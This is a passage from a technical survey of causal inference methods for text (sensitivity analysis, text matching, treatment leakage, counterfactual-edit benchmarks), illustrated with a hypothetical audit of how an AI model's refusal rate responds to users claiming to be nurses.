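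The phrase "without assumptions" in Ding and VanderWeele's title applies only to their statement of how strong a confounder must be. They acknowledge that choosing particular values for the strengths could count as an assumption.

*Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022) shows that this judgment can be badly wrong. The study used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to examine whether people who had taken certain painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis. It treated 14 recorded factors as the complete set of confounders, then left them all out. The risk ratio rose from 1.15 to 1.24, a bias of only 7%, even though the two strengths of the omitted factors were 9.93 and 261, far above the E-value of 1.79.

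The strengths were so large because they are maximums over every combination of the 14 factors, including very rare ones. A set of confounders can therefore be far stronger than the E-value and still bias the result only slightly. The E-value can also make a result look more robust than it is, since messages contain many modest features that may add up to a strong one. If five independent features are each 1.5 times as common among the partners' messages, the combination of all five is 7.6 times as common there.

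### Omitted variable bias in text

Omitted variable bias is the error in an estimate that comes from leaving out a relevant variable. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) notes that researchers often work out only its direction. Formal methods also put a bound on its size.

In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael adapt one of these methods to text. They divide a text into focal language (the concept) and non-focal language (everything else). The isolated effect is the average difference in outcome between texts with and without the focal language when the non-focal language has the same distribution in both groups. They distinguish it from the natural effect, which also includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies the concept.

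Researchers adjust for a summary of the non-focal language, such as a set of labels or an embedding. Two measures describe how good the summary is, and smaller values are better for both. Fidelity, σ², is the average squared error when predicting the outcome from the concept and the summary. Overlap, ν², is the average squared weight that the estimate gives each text. A text with the concept gets the weight 1/e, where e is the propensity score, and a text without it gets −1/(1 − e), so scores near 0 or 1 make ν² very large.

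The bias then satisfies

|bias| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D

where C_Y and C_D describe the omitted features. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that they would explain. C_D² is the proportion by which adding them would increase ν².

Suppose the nurse audit's metadata don't predict refusals, so the only information is the two refusal rates, 18% and 26%. The average squared error is then 0.17. Half the messages contain the claim, so every weight is 2 or −2 and ν² is 4. Therefore σν = √0.68 = 0.82. The robustness value is the estimated effect divided by σν, which is 0.08/0.82, or 0.097. Omitted features can explain away the gap only if C_Y times C_D is at least 0.097.

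High-risk wording would explain 19% of the remaining variation in refusals and increase ν² by 5%. This makes C_Y 0.43 and C_D 0.23, with a product of 0.099. The bias could therefore be at most 8.2 points, just enough to account for the 8-point gap.

Adding the wording to the summary would improve fidelity, lowering σ² from 0.17 to 0.14, but worsen overlap, raising ν² from 4 to 4.2. Lin and colleagues call this the fidelity–overlap tradeoff.

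The researchers first tested the framework on Amazon reviews with invented counts of "helpful" votes. They calculated the votes from ten categories of words, such as internet slang, and added noise, so they knew each category's true effect. They then estimated the effect of one category while adjusting for between two and nine of the others. As they adjusted for more categories, the estimates moved closer to the true effect, fidelity improved, overlap got slightly worse, and the robustness value rose.

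Their other test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their starting weight, and the true effect came from a clinical trial. Almost every summary gave an estimate with the right sign, but all the 95% confidence intervals included zero as well as the true effect. The two summaries with the highest robustness values were a set of seven attributes that GPT-3.5 extracted from the posts and a set of scores on named categories. The category scores gave the estimate closest to the true effect. One large embedding had very poor overlap, and compressing it to 200 dimensions moved its estimate into the trial's confidence interval.

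These results support using the robustness value to compare summaries, though the evidence from real data is weak because the estimates were so noisy. The robustness value also has the estimated effect in its numerator, so a hidden feature that inflates the estimate can inflate the robustness value too.

### Judging whether a strength is plausible

An auditor can learn little from a threshold without some idea of how strong hidden features usually are. Rosenbaum found a Γ of about 6 for heavy smoking and lung cancer. *Food choice mimicry on a large university campus*, which matched pairs in a log of cafeteria purchases, reports values from 1.43 for pastries to 7.22 for condiments. The nurse audit's 1.34 is below all of these.

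However, the size of an effect isn't enough to show whether it is real. Zhang and Small describe a study in which 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 160 days longer than 1,000 similar patients who did not. Hidden factors would have had to add 100 days of survival for the result to be compatible with no effect, which sounds unlikely. But the researchers had not matched patients on the stage of their disease, and randomized trials later found no benefit. Hidden factors that contributed only 6 percentage points would have undermined another study, which found lasting depression in people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash. Zhang and Small still find that result fairly convincing because the study included only drivers who were not responsible for the crash, and such crashes happen almost at random. Users don't mention their jobs at random, so an auditor of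 chat logs can't rely on this argument.

Researchers often compare how strong a hidden feature would have to be with the strength of the features they recorded. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of which wording earns positive feedback online, added simulated confounders of increasing strength until the estimated effects stopped being significant. For most of the main effects, the simulated confounder had to explain over 13% of the variation, while the strongest recorded confounder explained 12%. Lin and colleagues instead dropped categories such as exercise and healing from their best summary, then masked drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss" in the posts. Even then, the lower limit on their point estimate stayed above zero.

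Such comparisons assume that the hidden feature is no stronger than the recorded ones, and the vitamin C study shows how this assumption can fail. In the nurse audit, suppose the strongest recorded feature changes refusals by 10 points and differs by 15 points between the groups before matching. A hidden feature of the same strength would create a bias of 1.5 points, so it would seem unable to explain the 8-point gap. But high-risk wording changes refusals by 40 points and differs by 20 points between the groups, so if it were the hidden feature, it would create a bias of 8 points, enough to explain the whole gap.

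Young and Dillon (2026) checked a sensitivity analysis against an experiment in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*. Microsoft had switched on a new Windows feature for a random group of devices while letting other users choose it. For the outcome the feature targeted, the estimate based on users' own choices was a 54% decline, but the experiment showed 43%. This biased estimate looked very robust because a confounder would have had to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both the choice and the outcome to bring it to zero. For a general measure of performance, the estimate agreed with the experiment but looked fragile because a confounder explaining 1.3% of the remaining variation in both would have been enough.

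This happened because the first effect was very large and the second tiny. The analysis correctly indicated that the first effect was real, but it did not test whether the estimated size was correct. Young and Dillon therefore recommend testing against values other than zero. If the company in the nurse audit cares only about effects above 3 points, the auditor should ask how strong a hidden feature would have to be to shrink the 8-point gap to 3. By the omitted-variable formula, C_Y times C_D would need to be only 0.061, compared with 0.097 to shrink the gap to zero.

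They also found that the recorded features predicted almost none of the targeted outcome, so those features were useless as a standard of comparison. An auditor can check for this by measuring how well the metadata predict refusals.

### Editing the suspected feature

An auditor who suspects high-risk wording can replace much of this guesswork with a measurement by rewriting the wording and running the model again. Cancer researchers don't have this option, because they can't change the stage of a patient's disease to see how much longer the patient lives.

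The auditor could take 200 of the partners' messages with high-risk wording and rewrite each one neutrally. "How much morphine before it gets dangerous?" might become "What is the maximum daily dose of morphine?" If the model refuses 50% of the originals and 10% of the rewrites, the wording raises refusals by 40 points. Labeling all the matched messages shows that the wording is 20 points less common in the nurses' messages than in the partners'. Multiplying the two gives a bias of 8 points, with a 95% interval of about 5.7 to 10.3 if each version runs once, so the wording can account for the entire gap.

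These edits have the same weaknesses as any others, so the auditor should compare them with paraphrases that keep the risky tone. A question about the maximum dose also differs slightly from a question about danger.

Errors in these edits matter less than errors in editing the claim itself. If the auditor adds "I'm a nurse" to messages and the edit distorts the refusal rate by 10 points, the estimated effect of the claim is wrong by 10 points. If rewriting the risky wording distorts the rate by the same amount, the correction is wrong by only 2 points, because the auditor multiplies the wording's estimated effect by the 20-point imbalance.

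The measured effect may also be smaller than the auditor feared. If the rewrites had lowered refusals by only 15 points, the wording would account for 3 of the 8 points. The auditor could then match on wording and repeat the sensitivity analysis on the remaining gap of about 5 points, considering only features that nobody has thought to edit.

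## What social science learned from adjusting for text

Social scientists have used text to correct for confounding for more than ten years, mostly to study events that happen outside the text. Roberts and colleagues, for example, studied how Chinese social media users are affected when a censor deletes one of their posts. The deletion is the treatment, and the outcome is what happens to the user in the following weeks. The text of the post is a confounder because it affects the censor's decision and also helps predict what the user will write next.

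*Adjusting for Confounders with Text* (Weld, West and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes studies in which text is the treatment, the outcome, a mediator or a confounder, and deals only with confounders. In a model audit, the text also contains the treatment. In the nurse audit, for example, one message contains both the claim to be a nurse, which is the treatment, and the wording and kind of question, which are confounders. The outcome is a model's reply instead of human behavior.

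Matching texts is harder in a model audit than in a study of censorship. When two users publish the same post, a censor may delete only one copy, so a social scientist could in principle match on every word. An auditor can't, because the inputs being compared have to differ. Other parts of an audit are easier. A censor may act on a user's past record, which the post doesn't show, while a model's reply depends only on its input. People also react to each other's posts, whereas an auditor can run every message in a separate conversation.

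The lessons about summarizing text carry over best to auditing. Social scientists and auditors both have to reduce a text to something they can match on, and losing a confounder in the summary biases the estimate in the same way wherever the treatment comes from.

### Topical inverse regression matching

Roberts and colleagues developed topical inverse regression matching, which summarizes each text by its topics and its individual words. Topics matter because censors may delete more posts about some subjects than others. The method also accounts for individual words because a censor who searches for "protest" may delete even posts that only mention the word in passing.

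The first step is to fit a topic model. This treats every text as a mixture of topics and every topic as a set of probabilities for words. In the version they use, the probabilities also depend on whether the text received the treatment:

P(word c | topic r, treatment t) ∝ exp( m_c + κ_{r,c} + κ_{t,c} + κ_{t,r,c} )

Here m_c reflects how common the word is overall. The κ terms, most of which are close to zero, adjust this for the topic, the treatment, and the combination of the two.

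The second step is to calculate the share of each text that belongs to each topic. The model has different word probabilities for treated and untreated texts, so the researchers recalculate the untreated texts' shares as if those texts had been treated. This makes the shares comparable.

The third step is to calculate a score, called the projection, for how typical a text's words are of treated texts. For a text of L words, in which word l is w_l and belongs to topic r_l, it is

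ρ = (1/L) Σ_l ( κ_{t,w_l} + κ_{t,r_l,w_l} )

with t set to "treated". Suppose two ten-word posts describe the same march and differ in one word. The first has "protest", with weights of 1.5 in general and another 0.5 within this topic. The second has "parade", with a total weight of −0.5, and all the other words have weights of zero. The projections are 0.20 and −0.05. The two posts have almost the same topics, but the projection separates them.

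The last step is coarsened exact matching on the topic shares, the projection and any attributes from outside the text. By default, each topic's share is divided into two ranges, below and above 10% of the text. These ranges are wide, but two texts must fall in the same range for every topic to match.

To use this method in the nurse audit, the auditor would first have to delete the claim, as with propensity scores. Words such as "PRN" would then get the large weights, so the method would match messages with similar amounts of clinical shorthand.

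The researchers tested the method on 3,201 articles about international relations. They simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on whether the article used quantitative methods, then matched the articles without using that variable. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with a true effect of −0.2.

| Matching on | Average bias | Intervals containing the true effect | Articles kept |
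|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.113 | 0% | 3,201 |
| Topics | −0.034 | 55% | 2,143 |
| Projection | −0.032 | 46% | 2,693 |
| Both | −0.022 | 83% | 1,447 |

Using both summaries removed about 80% of the bias but dropped more than half of the articles. The simulated effect was the same for every article, so dropping articles could not change the right answer. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test easier for their method.

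### Censored posts on Weibo

For the censorship study, Roberts and colleagues used posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Other researchers had collected the posts as they appeared and later checked which ones had disappeared. The study followed 4,685 users who had at least one post censored in the first half of 2012. For each of their posts censored in the second half of the year, the candidate matches were uncensored posts from the same day with fairly similar wording. This gave 21,503 censored and 54,138 uncensored posts.

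The study fitted 100 topics and also matched posts on their date, how often the user had posted and how often censors had removed the user's posts. It matched 305 censored posts, only 1.4% of the total, to 574 uncensored ones. Compared with the full set of censored posts, a larger share of the 305 were about local environmental protests and a smaller share were about human rights lawyers and central politics, so the results are least informative about some of the most sensitive subjects.

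Over the next four weeks, censors removed about 0.9% of the censored users' posts and 0.4% of their matches' posts. Another 25% of the censored users' posts and 20% of their matches' posts disappeared with an error message that usually indicates censorship. The censored users wrote about as much as their matches (600 posts on average, compared with 588). Being censored therefore seems to lead to more censorship without making people post less. Censors may watch these users more closely, or the users may respond by writing more provocative posts.

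A sensitivity analysis gave Γ values of 1.62 and 1.64 for the two kinds of disappearance. A hidden factor that multiplied the odds of censorship by about 1.6 could therefore explain either result, and the researchers call the findings somewhat sensitive. They also varied the number of ranges per topic from 2 to 15, which cut the matched sample from 8,283 posts to 50 but didn't change the conclusions. The results therefore don't depend on how finely the researchers divided the topics. This check can't detect a feature that both the topics and the projection miss, because every version would miss it.

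One of their published examples shows what such a feature might look like. The censored post is an angry account of residents in the city of Shifang refusing to serve food to the police who had beaten them. Its match is about the same protests but reads like an official notice that the government has canceled the industrial project that provoked them. Someone who writes the first post seems more likely to have trouble with censors later, even if they don't delete that post. Other published pairs are nearly word-for-word copies, so this one may not be typical, but it shows that matching on topics and vocabulary can pair texts with opposite attitudes.

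### Author gender and citations

The other application was a study of whether international relations scholars cite an article less because its authors are women. Women and men in the field write about different subjects and use different methods, which could also affect citations. In an earlier study, Maliniak, Powers and Walter had research assistants spend more than a year recording the content of articles by hand. After adjusting for these records, they estimated that articles by women received 4.7 fewer citations.

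Roberts and colleagues replaced the hand-coded records with their text summaries, using 15 topics. Of their 3,201 articles, 333 had only female authors. They also matched on the article's age, whether an author had tenure and whether the article appeared in one of three leading political science journals. The final regressions used 181 articles and gave a gap of 6.5 citations.

The similar result suggests that automatic summaries can replace much of the hand-coding, although nobody knows the true gap. The two estimates also describe different sets of articles. The matched articles by women were on average three years older than all articles by women, and 8 percentage points more likely to have a tenured author.

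The matches were broad, as expected with 15 topics. For instance, an article on why democracies win wars was paired with one on whether outside intervention prolongs civil wars. Roberts and colleagues found that, after matching, a hidden factor would need a Γ of about 1.9 to overturn the result, up from 1.24 before. They call 1.9 a middling value.

### Clinical notes

Hospital records contain both measurements and text, so researchers can use them to see what the text adds. *Leveraging text data for causal inference using electronic health records* (Mozer, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) extended the study of heart ultrasound and sepsis in which matching on nurses' notes had hardly changed the result. It used a larger group of 2,625 intensive-care patients, 1,333 of whom had the scan, and added notes by doctors and other staff.

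They first matched patients on a propensity score from 45 recorded variables. In a second version, they used that score to narrow the candidates, then chose those whose notes had the most similar word counts.

| Matching | Survival without the scan | Survival with the scan | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 72.7% | 0.6 points (2.6) |
| Recorded variables | 63.4% | 72.6% | 9.2 points (2.8) |
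| Recorded variables and notes | 65.1% | 72.6% | 7.5 points (2.7) |

The recorded variables changed the estimate far more than the notes did, but the notes contained differences that the variables missed. Before matching, 16 of 30 clinical terms chosen with doctors' help were noticeably unbalanced. Matching on the recorded variables did little to balance many of them, while adding the notes improved the balance considerably. The notes also helped fill in missing measurements, reducing prediction errors by 6% to 18%. An auditor whose log lacks some metadata could use the messages to help fill it in.

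Mozer and colleagues also tried embeddings from a language model trained on medical text, but judged that word counts better captured clinically relevant terms.

No one knows the true effect of the scan, so better balance doesn't prove that 7.5 is closer to it than 9.2. The researchers suggest comparing how sensitive the two results are to hidden bias, but don't do so. Adjusting for notes written at admission also can't account for what happened later. Patients who had the scan spent an average of 10.2 days in intensive care, compared with 4.9 for the others, some of whom may have died or left before anyone could scan them.

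### Two tweets by the same author

In all these studies, the treatment came from outside the text. *The effect of wording on message propagation* (Tan, Lee and Pang, 2014) is an early example that is closer to a model audit, because it studied the effect of the wording itself. It compared tweets in which the same author had shared the same link in different words, to see which wording spread further.

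These are matched natural pairs. The texts in each pair share an author, which holds fixed everything about that person, including things nobody recorded, and a link, which holds the subject fixed. Matching with a topic model or embedding could not guarantee either.

The closest equivalent to this design in an audit is a matched pair from a single user. The design still has two problems. First, people see one tweet before the other, and the author may have written the second because the first did badly, much as a chatbot user may add a claim after a refusal. Second, two wordings usually differ in several ways at once. If a tweet that asks for retweets is also shorter, a single pair can't separate the effect of asking from the effect of length.

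### Nine methods, different answers

None of these applications had a known answer. Weld and colleagues first checked whether common methods at least agree with each other. They compared nine methods that estimate propensity scores: logistic regression and a small neural network, each with four ways of summarizing text, and a larger model of their own based on the language model BERT. In one test, they examined whether Reddit users post less after a moderator removes one of their posts, and in another, whether a writer's gender affects a post's score. The estimates differed. In the moderation test, some methods found a significant effect and others did not, even though the methods predicted the treatment about equally well.

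They then created data with known effects. They took real posting histories from Reddit and Twitter, up to 60 posts long, and randomly divided the users into two classes. In most tests, they marked users in the first class by adding an invented post, such as one about a cancer diagnosis. These users had a 90% chance of treatment and the others 10%. Treatment raised the chance of the outcome from 10% to 90% in the first class, and the chance was 90% in the second class regardless. The true average effect is therefore 0.40. But without the text, an analyst would compare

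treated: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.90

untreated: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

and find an effect of only 0.08, a bias of −0.32. In a basic version of this test, methods based on topic models did no better than ignoring the text. The researchers think the topic model, which summarizes text without regard to the treatment, loses a single telling post among dozens of others. Topical inverse regression matching adds the projection to deal with this weakness, but they did not test it.

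Across 648 experiments, the choice of text summary mattered much more than whether the researchers used the propensity scores for weighting, grouping or matching. The BERT-based model usually did best, but it did worse than simple word counts when trained on few users, and it was poor at distinguishing histories with three health posts from histories with one. None of the methods could distinguish a health post at the beginning of a history from one at the end. An auditor who matches whole conversations on word counts would similarly miss the difference between a claim made before a refusal and one made after it.

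When the treated and untreated groups differed more, the methods predicted the treatment more accurately but their effect estimates got worse, because the groups overlapped less.

In the most worrying test, the true average effect was zero, but eight of the nine methods found a significant effect. This "placebo test" was harder than its name suggests because treatment had a large positive effect in one class and an equally large negative effect in the other, so a method had to weight the two classes correctly to get zero. The result is strong evidence that these methods get the weights wrong, but it doesn't show how often they would find an effect when treatment does nothing to anyone.

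### Synthetic texts

In *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021) generated texts in which a hidden confounder made some words more likely and others less likely. This let them control how clearly the confounder showed in the writing. The true effect was always 0.1, but an analyst who ignored the text would estimate −0.1, an error of 0.20.

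One study compared four methods on 10,000 texts at a time. The first matched texts on topics, the second matched them on propensity scores, and the third used propensity scores as weights. The fourth trained a classifier to recognize the confounder from labeled examples, then corrected for the classifier's known error rate. The simplest texts used a vocabulary of 16 words, and the most realistic came from a small version of GPT-2.

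| Method | Error on 16-word-vocabulary texts | Error on GPT-2 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on topics | 0.01–0.19 | 0.16–0.20 |
| Matching on propensity | 0.05–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |
| Weighting by propensity | 0.01–0.19 | 0.09–0.20 |
| Labeling the confounder | 0.00–0.11 | 0.01–0.10 |

The ranges run from texts in which the confounder was obvious to texts in which it barely showed. On the GPT-2 texts, matching on topics removed at most a fifth of the error, and propensity methods removed about half at best. These methods used simple word counts, so a modern language model would probably capture more. But GPT-2's writing is much simpler than real text, which makes the poor results more worrying.

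Labeling the confounder worked best because the classifier learned to recognize the feature that caused the bias. When the classifier was more than 80% accurate, the estimated effect was within 0.05 of the truth. Predicting the *treatment* more accurately did not help. On GPT-2 texts, the propensity model's accuracy had almost no correlation with the error of the estimate.

For an auditor who suspects a particular feature, this is a good reason to label it directly instead of trusting a general summary to include it. The correction for labeling errors is simple. If a labeler marks a share a of the messages that have the feature and a share b of those that don't, and marks a share m overall, the true share is

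p = (m − b) / (a − b)

The imperfect labeler of high-risk wording in the nurse audit marks 80% of high-risk messages and 10% of the rest. It marks 24% of the nurses' messages and would mark 38% of their original partners'. The true shares of high-risk messages are therefore (0.24 − 0.10)/0.70 = 20% and (0.38 − 0.10)/0.70 = 40%, and this 20-point difference is the full imbalance that produced the false 8-point gap. Matching on the same labels had left half of that gap in place. The auditor can estimate the labeler's two rates, a and b, from a hand-checked sample of labels in each group.

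### A randomized trial with confounding added

Simulated outcomes may be easier or harder to predict than real ones. Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* by starting from a real experiment. A search engine for academic papers had randomly changed the order of two buttons to see whether this would get more people to click on a new reading tool. The researchers used 4,379 of the experiment's roughly 70,000 observations, all for papers in physics or medicine. In this subset, putting the new button first raised the click rate by 9.6 percentage points.

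They then created confounding by discarding some observations, so that the new button came first for 85% of the remaining papers in one field and 15% in the other. If the original split was even, this means keeping every observation with the more common order for its field and about 18% (0.15/0.85) of the rest. The method preserves the mix of fields because changing it could make the true effect impossible to recover, a flaw in an earlier method of discarding observations.

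The analysts' methods used only word counts from each paper's title and abstract, without the paper's field. The field was the confounder, and the word counts were enough to identify it almost perfectly. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Linear models | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks from the text | 14.0 | 2.3 |
| Weighting by propensity | 4.5 | 1.3 |
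| Double machine learning | 18.3 | 1.2 |

Double machine learning predicts both the treatment and the outcome from the text, then relates the parts of each that it could not predict. Ignoring the text gave an average error of 2.0 points, and adjusting for the true field gave 1.2. The best methods did about as well as adjusting for the true field, while all three linear versions did worse than no adjustment.

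Keith and colleagues think the trouble arose because clicks were rare. Only 7% of observations had one, and the smallest group of papers had 34 clicks. Both kinds of model predicted clicks in new data about equally poorly, so an analyst would not have learned from the usual check of predictive accuracy to avoid the linear models.

Refusals may be just as rare in an audit. Matched pairs avoid part of this problem, since the auditor can subtract one observed refusal rate from another without predicting either from the text. An auditor can also copy the test by adding the claim to a random half of the messages, running the model, and measuring the effect. The auditor could then create a known bias by discarding messages so that the claim appears more often with low-risk wording, and see how much of that bias the planned matching removes. The edits may be artificial, but this would affect both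 sides of the comparison equally.

### Text that reveals the treatment

In the button experiment, the papers' abstracts could not reveal which button came first, but many other texts do reveal the treatment. *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson, 2022) calls this treatment leakage, which occurs when the text W still depends on the treatment T among cases with the same confounder U.

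Leakage can destroy overlap, because the text reveals who was treated. If the treatment changed the text, matching on that text can also create bias. Suppose doctors write "stable" about patients who were never very ill and about sicker patients whom a drug has helped. Among patients with "stable" in their notes, those who took the drug were sicker to begin with, so comparing them with the others makes the drug look worse than it is.

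Daoud and colleagues simulated documents in which some paragraphs reflected the confounder and others the treatment. The true effect was 5.

| Adjusting for | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No text | −2.3 | −4.2 to −0.1 |
| The full text | −7.0 | −9.4 to −4.6 |
| Text without the treatment paragraphs | 3.5 | 1.2 to 5.8 |
| Text without the treatment or confounder paragraphs | −2.9 | −5.1 to −0.6 |

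Adjusting for the full text was worse than ignoring it. Removing the right paragraphs fixed most of the problem, but removing too many brought back the original confounding. In the simulation, the researchers knew exactly which paragraphs to remove, which nobody knows with real documents. Removing paragraphs is also easiest when the text that reveals the treatment is separate from the text that reveals the confounder.

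Leakage is unavoidable in a model audit, because the treatment is in the text by definition. More capable language models can make it worse, since a representation that captures more of the text also captures more of the treatment. Neubrander and colleagues propose comparing the lowest possible error when predicting the treatment from the representation with the lowest possible error when predicting it from the true confounders. If the first error is higher, the representation has missed some confounding, and if it is lower, the representation contains information about the treatment that doesn't come from the confounders.

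In the nurse audit, a classifier can identify the nurses' messages from high-risk wording alone with an error of 40%. If a classifier using embeddings has an error of only 5%, it must also be relying on an unlisted confounder or a trace of the claim.

For embeddings, Neubrander and colleagues train the model on texts with placeholders, then apply it to the original texts. The model can't learn to rely on the masked words during training, and the final texts contain no placeholders that could reveal the treatment. This doesn't guarantee overlap, so they recommend checking what share of the texts still have propensity scores away from 0 and 1.

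## Experiments that scored matched pairs against edits

Social scientists who match texts rarely know the true effect, so they can seldom tell which method came closest to it. Researchers who study how concepts influence language models have built benchmarks with a reference answer for each text, and four of their studies help compare matched texts with edits. In a 2023 study of restaurant reviews, edits came much closer to the reference than matches did, but in a January 2026 study matches came closer. The two benchmarks used different methods to produce their reference answers, which may matter more than any difference between matching and editing.

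### How the benchmarks measure error

CEBaB (Abraham et al.) takes the true effect to be the difference in a model's output between a restaurant review and a human-edited version of it. Each evaluated method gets only the original review and has to estimate this difference.

The models predict star ratings, so each output is a list of five probabilities and each effect is a list of five changes. Let h be the effect according to the human edit and m the method's estimate. The benchmark compares them with three distances:

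L2 distance = ‖h − m‖

cosine distance = 1 − (h · m) / (‖h‖ ‖m‖)

norm difference = | ‖h‖ − ‖m‖ |

Cosine distance compares only the direction of the two effects, norm difference compares only their size, and L2 distance depends on both. An invented example shows how they work:

| Text | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with bad service | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
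| Human edit, with good service | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Natural match, with good service | 0% | 0% | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The human edit gives an effect of (−0.1, −0.1, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and the match gives (−0.1, −0.2, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4). The L2 distance between the two effects is 0.24, the cosine distance is 0.11, and the norm difference is 0.14. Later studies average these three measures, which gives an error of 0.16 here.

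Both effects are differences from the model's output on the original text, so with a single match, the L2 distance between them equals the distance between the model's outputs on the match and on the human edit. Moving probability q from one rating to another produces a distance of q√2, or about 0.14 for every 10 percentage points.

### Early results on restaurant reviews

Abraham and colleagues used this measure to test methods for explaining a model's behavior. One method fitted a regression that predicted the model's output from the review's labels. Another compared group averages, so it gave the same estimate for every review. Others looked for the concept in the model's internal representations or removed it from them. The baseline used an unedited review with the right labels. Most of the methods could not beat this baseline, and Gat and colleagues later described it as better than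 all of them.

One likely reason is that only the baseline ran the model on a second complete text. The experiment showed that a roughly matched review is a reasonable substitute for an edit, but it could not show which is better, because it used the edits as the correct answers.

Wu and colleagues trained explanation models, which they call causal proxy models, on human edits or natural matches. In the simpler design, the proxy receives the original review plus a marker for the change, such as "service becomes good", and learns to predict what the original model would output on the counterfactual text.

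Proxies trained on either human edits or matched pairs outperformed earlier methods on CEBaB. This is encouraging for matching, because a proxy trained on many loosely matched pairs can learn what they have in common and ignore the quirks of each one. A comparison of the two training sets on CEBaB would still favor the human edits, since crowdworkers also wrote the benchmark's answers.

### Edits ahead of matches in 2023

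Gat and colleagues compared matched pairs with edits directly. They estimated the effects of 24 changes, six for each of the four aspects, on three small classifiers and two Llama 2 models. The table gives the average error across all changes and models, using either one substitute text or ten.

| Source of the substitute text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
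| Edits by ChatGPT, with three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Edits by ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with their trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on the aspect labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching on general-purpose embeddings | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| A random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Matching with an encoder trained on star ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
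| Matching on propensity scores | 0.70 | 0.57 |

For DistilBERT, one of the small classifiers, the trained encoder's matches had an average L2 distance of 0.66, equivalent to moving 47% of the probability from one star rating to another. The edits had distances of 0.38 to 0.43, equivalent to moving 27% to 30%. Neither method is precise for a single review, but edits are clearly better at reproducing the effects of the human edits.

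Using ten texts helped every method, but it helped matching more than editing, probably because ten edits of one review share most of their words and therefore many of their errors. Ten random reviews did almost as well as a single match from the trained encoder (0.54 compared with 0.52), so much of the error with one match comes from the peculiarities of that text.

The encoder still had an average error of 0.52 when it was trained only on natural reviews, without any edits by a language model. The pool of candidates was so small that the variants hardly differed, but the result suggests that an auditor can try this cheaper version first.

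Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison with tweets about subjects such as feminism and climate change. GPT-4 rewrote most of the tweets to suggest a writer's age, gender or job, and also wrote the reference edits. Candidate matches were always about a different subject from the tweet being matched, which made matching harder. The average error was 0.39 for ChatGPT's edits, 0.59 for matches chosen by the trained encoder and 0.66 for random matches. Each figure averages the version that used one text and the version that used ten.

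The writer's characteristics had little effect on ChatGPT, one of the two models in this test. Its edits had a small L2 distance, 0.22, but a cosine distance of 0.74, because the direction of an effect close to zero is mostly noise. Many effects in a safety audit may be this small, so an average that includes cosine distance could make a good estimate look poor.

### Why two matching methods failed

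Propensity matching did slightly worse than random choice on the reviews and about the same on the tweets, probably because of how the researchers computed the scores.

Suppose the change is from bad service to good, and a classifier estimates the probability that each review describes good service. A review with a rude waiter gets 0.02. The candidates all describe good service, so most get about 0.98. The closest match to 0.02 is the candidate with the lowest score, perhaps a review at 0.55 that calls the waiter "nice enough once he finally came". The method therefore selects reviews that barely express the new value, and it selects the same few for almost every original. A random choice would usually be a typical example of good service. Using ten matches doesn't solve the problem, because they are the ten least typical candidates.

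The encoder trained on star ratings failed for a different reason. It learned to place reviews with the same rating close together, but changing the service changes the rating. Suppose a three-star review praises the food and complains about the waiter. The encoder may match it with another three-star review that praises the waiter and complains about the food. The model rates both at three stars, so the service appears to have no effect. In the nurse audit, an encoder trained to predict refusals could make the same mistake by pairing messages that the model refuses equally often.

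### Large errors on single texts can leave the average intact

These scores measure the error on each text before averaging, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. An auditor who wants an average effect needs them to cancel, so they may prefer a method that does badly on these scores.

Suppose the claim to be a nurse lowers the refusal rate by 10 percentage points for every message. Estimates from single matched pairs are off by 40 points, half of them too high and half too low. Edits always show a drop of 5 points, because the clinical shorthand left in the message still identifies the writer as a nurse. On the benchmark, the edits would look eight times as accurate, with an error of 5 points instead of 40. But averaging over more messages doesn't reduce the edits' error, while the average of 400 independent matched pairs has a standard error of only 2 points.

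This works only if the matches' errors average zero. In the restaurant reviews, people who praise the service probably tend to praise the food too, so random matches would exaggerate the effect of service even in a very large sample. The error scores for single texts combine this bias with noise that averages out, and do not show how much of each there is.

### A known causal model reverses the order

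Toker and colleagues argue that human edits are the wrong reference. Their benchmark, LIBERTy, starts from a causal model they wrote, so they know how every concept affects the others. It has three sets of texts, which are used to predict workplace violence from interviews with nurses, a disease from forum posts about symptoms, and a job applicant's quality from a personal statement. The texts in each set average about 310 to 350 words.

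For each text, a program draws the concepts' values from equations with random noise. GPT-4o then writes the text from these values, a persona and a template. In the job applications, one of the equations is

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

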